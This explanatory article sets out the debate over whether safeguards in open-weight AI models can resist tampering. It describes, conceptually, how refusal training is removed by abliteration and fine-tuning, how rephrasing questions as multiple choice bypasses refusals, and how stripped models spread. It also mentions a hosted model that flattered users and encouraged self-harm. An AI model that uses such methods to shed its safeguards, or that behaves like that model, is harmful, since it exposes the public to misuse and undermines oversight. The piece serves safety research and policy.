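# Can Open-Weight AI Models Be Made Tamper-Resistant? The Arguments on Both Sides

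## Open weights, safeguards and what tamper resistance means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Many developers build safeguards into a model before release by training it to decline dangerous requests or trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Tampering means changing the released model so that a safeguard weakens or a harmful ability appears. Tamper resistance is how much effort this takes while the model stays useful.

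Researchers disagree about how tamper-resistant an open-weight model can be and how much that resistance is worth. Some hold that nobody can secure weights that are already public. Others think partial resistance is worth having because it makes attacks harder. A third group argues that developers should judge every release as if the safeguards had already been removed. The question has become more pressing as open models have improved. According to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), open models trailed the best closed models by less than twelve months, while techniques for reducing their risks remained immature.

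### What a download hands over

A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. A small research model may have seven billion weights; gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, has more than a hundred billion. Any safety behaviour the developer trained into the model is stored in these weights, so anyone who can edit them can change that behaviour.

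A company that keeps its weights private can also screen each request sent to its servers before the model receives it, and each answer before the customer does. It can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. None of this applies to a downloaded model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by 22 researchers, calls external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The filter is a separate program, and the user can choose not to run it. The developer can't monitor use either, since no request passes through its servers.

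A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

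Altered models spread in the same way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research group 10a Labs, counts 3,471 models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour, excluding repackaged copies. Other users had repackaged each of these models 2.4 times on average, so deleting an original usually leaves copies elsewhere. The counts are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the entries and one set of weights can appear under several of them.

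### How safeguards go in and come out

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when the model acquires most of its knowledge. The model predicts the next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the developer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a step.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, businesses use it to adapt a model to their own documents, and attackers use it to undo safeguards. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made fine-tuning far cheaper by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added beside them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reported that for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of values to train by a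 factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

Refusal training, the most common safeguard, is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes only how the model responds to those requests and does not remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

Refusal removal, often called abliteration, reverses this by editing the model with little or no further training. It grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that a model's tendency to refuse depended on one pattern in its internal activity, and that suppressing this pattern largely disabled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, compared eleven groups of refusals and found distinct patterns for different categories, and some components of refusal remained after one was suppressed.

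Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. The developer trains the model on dangerous material in a way that disrupts how it processes that material, while also training it on ordinary material to preserve its other knowledge and abilities.

Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, by removing dangerous material before the model trains on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biology in which a list of suspect terms flags documents and a small classifier then selects which of those to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

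### Refusal and ignorance

A model can fail to answer a question either because it refuses to give information it has learned or because it lacks that information. The two cases can look alike from the outside, and much of the dispute depends on the difference.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) show in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that a model can refuse questions it has the knowledge to answer, and that changing the format of the question can be enough to get the answer. They took a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and rewrote each as an open question without the answer options. They put the open versions repeatedly to two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Llama refused a substantial share of them. When the same questions came with lettered options, it almost never refused, and it picked the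 right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused. Qwen refused the open questions much less often, so the evidence comes mainly from Llama.

This difference affects what an attacker has to do. A small amount of training can change a model's habit of refusing. If the model lacks the knowledge itself, the attacker has to find suitable text and train on enough of it for the model to learn the subject. O'Brien and colleagues built their filtered models on the hypothesis that this would be much harder than undoing refusal.

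Researchers disagree about whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents unlearning as a way to remove dangerous knowledge, so that someone who talks the model out of its refusals still can't get the information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) traces a rival account through the earlier literature, in which such training hides a capability but leaves the underlying information in the weights. One practical test is to fine-tune the model on unrelated text. If the dangerous answers return, the information was still in the weights.

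Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has drawbacks and leaves gaps. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning how attacks on computer systems work may harm defenders as much as attackers, because defenders use the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They add that someone able to find the passage could have read it without the model, which would limit how much the model helps. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search the web better than novices, the same may hold for models, and they know of no tests of this in large models.

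### Resistance as a quantity

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, define tampering attacks as changes to a model's weights or to its internal activity while it runs. For attacks that work by fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues turn resistance into a number, the recovery time:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

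Here θ stands for the released weights and θ<sub>t</sub> for the weights after the attacker has made t updates. L is the loss on a harmful task, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the attacker wants. 𝔼 is an average over the randomness in the attack, such as the order of the examples. The attacker succeeds when the average loss falls to the threshold ε or below. Recovery time is the smallest number of updates needed to reach that point, and it is infinite if the attacker never does.

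The remaining symbol, A, stands for the attack, including which weights the attacker trains, by what method, and how large the updates are. A recovery time is meaningful only for a specified attack. Suppose that one attack on a model needs 10,000 updates, another 900 and another 40. A developer who tried only the slowest would report a resistance of 10,000, but an attacker who can choose any of the three needs only 40 updates. Rosati and colleagues therefore define a model's resistance to a set of attacks as its resistance to the fastest one. Safe makers similarly rate a safe in minutes against a stated set of tools. Casper and colleagues observe that developers of defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers usually break the defences within several hundred steps.

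The definition also needs a limit on how much usefulness a model can lose, and that limit has to apply to both developers and attackers. A developer could make a model almost impossible to misuse by making it almost useless, and an attacker can damage a model too. In *TamperBench*, a toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B purely for harmful answers, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The model had stopped refusing, but it had also lost much of the competence that would make its answers dangerous. *TamperBench* therefore counts an attack as successful only if the general-knowledge score drops by no more than a tenth of its original value.

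Steps are still an imperfect unit, and researchers report them mainly because they are easy to count. One step may process a handful of examples or thousands, and the computing it takes varies greatly with the size of the model. The 10,000-step attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their 6.9-billion-weight models took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Removing a model's refusals may take no training steps at all, so a step count does not capture it. A real attacker is concerned with the total computing, data, skill and time that recovery requires.

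### What the tests measure

StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, scores a model's answer to a forbidden request from 0 to 1. A second model acts as grader. It records whether the answer was a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it was, and the ratings are then on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

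Souly and colleagues' test gives a score of 0 both to refusals and to answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful. Earlier tests had often counted such answers as successes. One earlier group had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the output was vacuous or incoherent. Their score therefore combines a model's willingness to answer with its ability to do so. However, they chose 313 requests that a person with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour, so a score near 1 shows that a model no longer refuses but provides little evidence about whether it could help with a weapon.

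MMLU-Pro (Wang et al., 2024) measures general knowledge and reasoning, and researchers use it to check whether a model is still useful. It is harder than the older MMLU test and has ten answer options per question instead of four, so blind guessing scores 10% instead of 25%. It has over 12,000 questions in 14 subjects (*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, 2026).

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the question set that Epifantsev and colleagues rewrote, tests hazardous knowledge with four options per question. The version they used has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, left out truly sensitive information and asked about neighbouring topics, reasoning that a model without the neighbouring knowledge probably lacks the sensitive knowledge too. A low score is therefore more informative than a high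 one. A model that scores well may still be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

WMDP's multiple-choice format also lets a model score points without knowing the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They used two stricter versions of the test. One drops questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and the other has the model assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. Models seldom refuse multiple-choice questions, so WMDP can test whether a model lacks knowledge but not whether its refusal training has held.

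### Three claims that run together

Sceptics of tamper resistance may mean that no safeguard can be permanent, that no safeguard can make an attack much harder, or that no safeguard can change what happens in the world. These are separate claims, but evidence for one is often used to support another. Researchers on both sides largely accept that no safeguard is permanent and disagree about the other two claims.

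The argument against permanent safeguards is that someone who controls the weights can train them on anything, and in the extreme can rebuild a missing ability from scratch. Casper and colleagues, several of whom design tamper-resistant models, concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They hope at most to make this laborious.

Even if every safeguard must eventually fail, it remains an open question how hard one can be to break. The cost could range from almost nothing to as much as training a comparable model from scratch. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether safeguards can be made resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier, since thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are also unsure how much the need for suitable training data would hinder an attacker, a difficulty that the price of computing time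 doesn't reflect.

Even a safeguard that takes great effort to remove may not prevent misuse. An attacker may use another model that has no safeguards, or find the same information in a library. One skilled person can also remove the safeguard and publish the modified model, and the repackaging that 10a Labs counted shows how readily others would pass it on. But a safeguard that a determined attacker could break in an afternoon can still be useful, because it might survive accidental tampering. Hossain and colleagues also describe this case, in which a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals.

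## The case that released weights can never be secured

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, called safeguards on open weights "effectively meaningless" in an October 2026 CBS News article, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI policy, headed a section of *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This." The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had earlier told an audience that releasing large models was like selling nuclear weapons at an electronics shop, because bad actors could then fine-tune them.

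Other prominent critics do not go this far. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open weights and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he also thought some research on safer open models might be promising, and he wanted testing to determine how large the risk is.

Tests of models stripped of their safeguards show why this view is attractive. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, but every model whose refusals had been removed through abliteration failed. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. The test measures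 whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer.

Four arguments support the view, and they do not all prove the same thing.

### Retraining

Anyone who downloads the weights can continue training them, on any data and for as long as they can afford. Whatever ability one developer can train into a model, someone else with the same resources and data can train into it too. It follows that undoing a safeguard can never cost more than building the ability from nothing:

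$$C_{\text{recover}} \le C_{\text{scratch}}$$

C<sub>recover</sub> is the cost of the cheapest way to turn the released weights into a model with the harmful ability, and C<sub>scratch</sub> is the cost of training such a model from scratch. C<sub>recover</sub> cannot exceed C<sub>scratch</sub>, because an attacker can always replace the released weights with random numbers and train the network as a developer would. This holds even for a model designed to deteriorate whenever anyone retrains it, since the attacker can discard its weights and be no worse off than before.

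The actual cost is usually far below this ceiling. Much of the expense of building a model goes into general abilities such as handling language and reasoning, which the downloaded model already has. An attacker pays only to add what is missing, and if the safeguard is refusal training, no knowledge is missing. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain et al. (2023), who explain that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place, so a little further training revives them. In a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that current defences withstand only a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best.

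The retraining argument shows that no safeguard is permanent, as Casper and colleagues concede. But it sets only an upper limit on the attacker's cost, which for the most capable models is the price of a training run few organisations could afford. The argument is consistent with a safeguard that costs half that much to remove, which would stop nearly everyone, and with one that costs a few dollars, which would stop hardly anyone. Calling safeguards meaningless therefore requires a further reason to think the cost will be low.

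### Timing

A developer has to finish a model's defences before releasing its weights. Attackers can then work on their copies for years, using methods nobody had thought of at release, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A released model's resistance to tampering can therefore weaken over time but cannot improve.

The definition of resistance as recovery time under the fastest attack makes this exact:

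$$R(t) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}_t} \tau(\theta; A)$$

Here 𝒜<sub>t</sub> is the set of attacks known at time t, and τ(θ; A) is the recovery time under attack A. The weights in a downloaded copy don't change, but the set of known attacks grows. Adding an attack can lower the minimum recovery time or leave it unchanged, so even if a developer tests its model against every attack known on release day, the resistance it reports is the highest the model will ever have.

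Publishing a repaired version does not solve this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an update to an open model works only where people choose to install it, which an attacker has no reason to do. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. Mowshowitz notes that open weights cannot have a kill switch either. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large providers to be able to shut down their models, but it covers only hosted models.

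Attacks have become easier in the way the argument predicts. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but automated tools now let ordinary users do it. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the tools, said in a Financial Times investigation that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times). Google replied that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models. However, the listings reflect popularity as well as ease, and all of this evidence concerns refusals. It doesn't show how quickly attackers would get better at adding knowledge that a model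 never had.

The timing argument, like the retraining argument, shows that safeguards are not permanent, and it adds a reason to distrust figures from release day. It does not show how fast resistance falls. A model that started with very high resistance might keep enough of it for years, which could be long enough. Tse and colleagues treat the danger of an ability as depending partly on how well society can withstand it at the time. By that reasoning, a safeguard that eventually fails may still have given society time to prepare.

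### Dual use

People want models that are good at biology and programming. Harmful uses of these subjects draw on much the same knowledge as beneficial ones, and a model that understands a subject needs relatively few examples to learn something closely related. A model good enough to be worth releasing will therefore also learn the harmful uses quickly. In an analysis of open-weight policy, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write that people can fine-tune the same weights for anything from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack.

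Computer security is the clearest case, because attackers and defenders rely on the same skills. Casper and colleagues say data filtering may be unable to separate offensive from defensive hacking. They also ask whether a dangerous ability could emerge from harmless data, because language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information. If so, a model might learn the ability even if every document in its training data were harmless. They don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need ever more filtering. Rosati and colleagues argue in formal terms that leaving out a harmful dataset does not limit the transferable knowledge a model gains from everything else.

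Biology fits the argument less well. Even a thorough understanding of the subject doesn't let a person or a model deduce the outcome of a particular experiment or the details of an unfamiliar laboratory procedure. An attacker would need to supply that information, and general competence would only help the model absorb it.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out an entire area of science or engineering can build fairly durable safeguards, while filtering out a niche topic does not. This partly supports the dual-use argument, because a narrow gap is easy to refill from the surrounding knowledge, and widening it takes more away from legitimate users. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised another drawback in The Irish Times, which is that a model that has never seen dangerous material may be too naive to notice when someone is using it maliciously.

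Of the four arguments, the dual-use argument bears most directly on whether any safeguard can make an attack much harder. It is strong for computer security, where the harmful and beneficial skills are nearly identical. It is weaker for biology, because there it depends on how quickly a generally competent model learns the knowledge it lacks, which only experiments can determine.

### Search

An attacker with a copy of the weights can try one method after another without anyone seeing the failures. The developer has to anticipate every method before release, because the attacker needs only one that works. Given enough attempts, somebody is likely to succeed.

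If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one does is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a 5% chance per attempt, a single try will probably fail, but fifty tries succeed 92% of the time.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing models with their safeguards removed, concludes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list methods that delete parts of the network, store the weights less precisely, merge the model with another or train a second model to imitate it. Researchers have not yet seriously tested tamper-resistant training against these methods. A developer could not practically test every attack anyway, because even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and training method.

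*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), citing Rando et al. (2025), says that defending open weights is strictly harder than defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Someone who has the weights can write jailbreaks and can also alter the model. A developer who wanted to secure open weights would therefore have to solve the jailbreak problem too, and nobody has solved it even for hosted models.

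The argument's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, fifty ways of suppressing its refusals will all fail for the same reason. The attacker's chances depend on how many different kinds of attack there are and whether one of them gets past the obstacle. Each attempt also uses resources, which add up over a long search. The attacker must also recognise success, which is easy when a model stops refusing. But a novice who has retrained a model on biology may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confidently stated mistake.

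Supporters of open release reply that defenders can search too, because any researcher can inspect the model and report its flaws. Many technology companies signed an open letter in July 2026 that made a similar claim. Amodei disputed the letter's assertion that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Mowshowitz objected that the benefit of having many people check open software's code mostly doesn't carry over to weights. One reason is that a software fix protects people who install the update, whereas an attacker can keep the old model. Outside scrutiny can still improve the next release.

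The search argument becomes stronger when successful attackers share the result, because unskilled users then don't need to remove the safeguards themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish it for people who can only download and run it. In late September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to a Tech Against Terrorism count reported by CBS News. Many of these are repackaged copies.

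The strongest support for the claim that safeguards cannot change real-world outcomes is that attackers can search for a way to remove them and then share the result. Once one person publishes a model without its safeguards, nobody else has to repeat the work, however difficult they would have found it. This argument requires someone who is both able and willing to do so. Thousands of people have published models that no longer refuse requests. Restoring dangerous biological knowledge would take rarer skills, and the people who have them may not want to share the result, so the figures for refusal removal do not necessarily apply.

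### Holding back part of the model

All four arguments assume that the attacker has the whole model in a usable form. Several apparent solutions would change that, and Casper and colleagues examine three: split deployment, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. In split deployment, the user downloads some layers and the developer keeps the rest on its server, so the two machines have to exchange intermediate results to produce an answer. An attacker could retrain the downloaded layers but could not run the complete model without the server, and the developer could cut off anyone it caught misusing the server.

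Splitting a model this way has two main difficulties. The first is that an attacker can try to reconstruct the hidden layers or train substitutes that imitate them. This is easy when the hidden part is small, and researchers don't know how the effort required grows with the size of the model or the share of it that stays private. Most existing work on splitting had other aims, such as fitting large models onto small devices or hiding the user's data from the developer. The second difficulty is delay. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token requires another exchange between the public and hidden parts. If an exchange took a twentieth of a second, communication alone would take 50 seconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

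Hardware locking lets a model run only on particular secure chips, which certify that they are authorised to run it. Conventional software has used similar locks. To prevent tampering, the lock would have to control retraining as well as ordinary use, and stop the chip's owner from copying out the weights. Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking is practical for open models, which people constantly adapt and move between machines, and expect it to be useful in niche applications at best. The specialised hardware could also exclude users with less money.

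Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For addition, the property is:

$$D(E(a) \oplus E(b)) = a + b$$

A computer can operate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a developer could publish an encrypted model and encrypt users' inputs through an online service that only it could provide. Users would run the model on their own machines but would have to send every question to the developer first. In a standard scheme, the developer would also need to decrypt the answers, because the key that decrypts an answer would also decrypt the weights. The main obstacle is size. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

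*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a set of proposals for governing open models, suggests a related approach called Deep-Lock, which might encrypt the weights so that only users with a key could modify them. It describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding. Encryption also doesn't protect the weights while the model runs in the ordinary way, because the computer needs the unencrypted weights in its memory, where its owner can copy them. Preventing this requires secure hardware or full homomorphic encryption, so the limits of those techniques apply here too. If the developer gives out a key, an authorised user could also leak it.

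Even if the engineering improved, these techniques would protect the model by withholding something that open release is meant to provide. Tse and colleagues say the benefits of open release include being able to inspect a model's internal workings, run it offline, keep sensitive data on the premises and adapt it to a neglected language. A split model needs the developer's server, a locked one restricts which machines the user can run it on, and an encrypted one hides the weights that researchers want to study. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. None of these arrangements offers that, since the developer or the chip maker can still block the model's use. Casper and colleagues therefore see them as possible intermediate stages rather than open-weight releases. At such a stage, they say, a developer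 can watch how people use a model before deciding whether to publish all of it.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, though without these techniques. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners examined the model first, Z.AI then widened access through its own servers, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The stages gave Z.AI time to look for problems but could not protect the weights once they were public. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a Californian start-up called Abliteration launched a version without many of the usual safeguards on August 31, the same month Z.AI released the model.

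## The case that partial resistance is worth having

Supporters of partial resistance accept that someone who holds a model's weights can eventually undo any safeguard in them. They want to make this hard enough that fewer people manage it, and that those who do take longer or end up with a worse model. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, an undated forum post, argues that research on tamper resistance can make tampering harder, and rejects the common inference that work on safeguards is futile because tampering is easy.

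### Raising the cost of misuse

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to state this view clearly. By the time the final version appeared in 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama had leaked online, although Meta had restricted access to them. The paper reviews the usual ways of controlling a model and finds that each becomes less effective once the weights circulate. Export controls on chips don't stop someone from adapting an existing model on ordinary hardware, and a licence doesn't restrain someone who ignores it. The paper concludes that developers should make the weights themselves as hard to misuse as possible, as a last line of defence.

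Their aim was to increase the computing, data and skill that a harmful use requires until an attacker "would rather start from scratch" than use the released model. For computing, they measure how much the release saves the attacker. In simplified notation:

$$\mathcal{E} = C(\theta^{r}) - C(\tilde{\theta})$$

A released model saves its user computing when reaching a given level of performance on a task takes less computing from its weights than from random ones. An ordinary model saves a great deal on many tasks. An ideal self-destructing model would also save a great deal on legitimate tasks, but nothing on the harmful one. A defender can't do better than that, because an attacker can always discard the released weights and train from scratch.

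Henderson and colleagues tested the idea on a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for the blocked task and adjusted the weights to make the attack fail. They then attacked the trained model themselves, trying 50 variations of fine-tuning with a limited number of examples. The model learned to identify gender about as poorly as one that started from random weights, and it could still identify professions.

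The demonstration was small, and it required knowing the harmful task in advance and having examples of it. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence and expected attackers to learn to overcome some techniques. An attacker could, for instance, reset parts of the network to get around the defence. But this would throw away some of the expensive pretraining that made the model worth stealing or downloading, and they counted that loss as a penalty the defence had imposed.

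In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied a related method to modern language models. They wrote that some people considered the problem intractable because no method had stood up well to attacks on the weights, and they presented their own results as evidence that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". They claimed resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, which is a much weaker claim than permanent resistance.

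The survey by Casper and colleagues, published in a machine-learning journal in March 2026, set out a research agenda of 16 open problems for achieving this aim. Its authors include Henderson and Dan Hendrycks, a leader of the Center for AI Safety project. They consider every available technique imperfect but expect several together to reduce the risk more than any one alone.

### What a higher cost could achieve

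Makers rate safes by how long they hold, and the comparison supports measuring a model's resistance by degree too. But a half-hour rating is useful for a safe because an alarm can bring a guard within that time. No one will interrupt an attacker working on downloaded weights at home, so a model's resistance has to outlast the attacker's money, skill or patience.

Many would-be misusers may have little of any of these. If N people want to misuse a model and B is the most that each is able and willing to spend, the number who succeed at cost C is:

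$$N_{\text{success}} = N \cdot \Pr(B \ge C)$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 such people, 900 would give up if the job cost more than $100, another 90 would go as far as $10,000, and ten would spend more. Raising the cost from almost nothing to $500 would stop 900 of them, and raising it again to $50,000 would stop at most another 100. On these invented figures, a fairly modest safeguard provides most of the benefit. The cost today is very low. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, said in the WXXI News report that internet access and a $400 laptop are now enough to remove a model's refusals.

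The argument assumes that each person pays to remove the safeguards themselves. If someone publishes a stripped copy, the others only need to download it. The argument also assumes that the most dangerous people are not concentrated among the ten with the largest budgets.

Partial resistance can also give defenders time between a model's release and the day someone first finds a way through its safeguards, because until then nobody has the unguarded version. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws that the model would help intruders find, and laboratories that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers. Defenders might already have a closed model with the same abilities to work with, because open models trail the best closed ones. A delay of several months would be valuable, but the 90 minutes that Weidmann reported for Google's Gemma 4 would be too short to help.

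Resistance would also help people who mean no harm. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may weaken the model's refusals by accident, because the training may do nothing to preserve them. Casper and colleagues, citing Qi et al. (2023) among others, list both benign fine-tuning and deliberate attacks among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe on release. The company may not notice, because it will probably test the model on its own work and not on dangerous requests. Open models also tend to be modified several times by different organisations, often in different countries, so someone may build a product on a model whose refusals an earlier user accidentally weakened, and it may be hard to establish who was responsible.

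A safeguard can more easily survive an honest user's ordinary training job than an attack, because an attacker looks for the fastest way to remove it. A safeguard that the best attack removes in 40 steps might still last through thousands of steps of training on customer-service transcripts. The sharing of stripped copies doesn't undermine this benefit, since a company that wants a safe model has no reason to download one. This argument for partial resistance depends less than the others on guesses about who the attackers are.

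An attack can also succeed but leave the attacker with a less capable model, as happened when Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B purely for harmful answers. A safeguard that forced this damage would reduce the harm even after someone had removed it. However, attackers choose their method, so this benefit disappears if even one method removes the safeguard and leaves the model's competence intact.

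Developers have legal and political reasons to want tamper resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that existing American law requires a developer to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that it may be liable if malicious people can easily adapt its model to cause critical harm. Henderson and colleagues worried that if people regularly used open models for harm, regulators would restrict access to them, since they had few other tools. Better safeguards might let open release continue. But a developer seeking legal or political protection could be satisfied with a safeguard that only looks strong. Casper and colleagues say that without shared tests of tampering, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

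### What the view has to show

These benefits depend on three conditions. Recovering the harmful ability must cost more than the relevant attacker will spend, this must remain true under attacks the designers did not foresee, and the released model must still be useful. Protection against accidents needs less, because ordinary fine-tuning takes the place of the attack. In symbols, the conditions are:

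$$\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} C(\theta_G; A) > B \qquad \text{and} \qquad U(\theta_G) \ge (1 - \delta)\,U(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model before the safeguard and θ<sub>G</sub> is the model with it. C is the cost of recovery under attack A, and B is the attacker's budget. The set 𝒜 contains every attack someone may find while the model is in use, including those unknown at release. U measures usefulness, and δ is the share of it that users will give up.

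The budget condition requires a developer to say whom the safeguard is meant to stop. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They also assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost, because at that point it would make sense to train a new model without safeguards. These limits are far apart. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, 500 steps would take less than an hour on two data-centre chips. A safeguard that holds for 500 steps might stop someone curious or impatient, but it would barely slow a funded group.

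An attacker's access to data can matter more than their computing power. Henderson and colleagues treat the two separately because an attacker with very few examples needs the released model to learn quickly from them, while one with plenty may be able to train even a random network for the task. Examples of a model complying with requests are easy to write, so scarcity of data does little to protect refusals. Reliable text on a specialised laboratory procedure is harder to find, so a defence that reduces how much the model learns from each example could seriously hinder an attacker there.

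Designers can't fully test whether their own defence meets the condition about unforeseen attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 attacks against theirs, many of which they had kept out of training. They added some of these attacks after seeing them break earlier versions of the method. But every attack was a form of fine-tuning, and the defence's designers chose them all. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who train models against simulated tampering have so far used only a narrow class of attacks. Stronger evidence has to come from outsiders who are trying to break the defence.

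The condition on usefulness rules out trivial defences, such as Tamirisa and colleagues' example of overwriting the weights with noise. But a good score on a general-knowledge test is not quite enough to meet the condition, because many people choose open models to adapt them. A defence that slowed all fine-tuning would protect the safeguard but remove much of the reason for publishing the weights. Henderson and colleagues showed that their model could still learn to identify professions, but their method had trained it on that task. They left open whether such a model could be fine-tuned easily for legitimate tasks its designers had not anticipated.

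### Neglect and early failures

Supporters say that few groups have worked seriously on the problem, so the failures to date are weak evidence of what is achievable. Casper and colleagues checked the published reports on ten widely downloaded families of open language models from 2025. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a test of the effects of tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported, but Casper and colleagues find that companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. For researchers, the work is risky and the reward limited, since even a good defence withstands only so much tampering. Some developers also make it legally or technically difficult for outsiders to test their safeguards in good faith.

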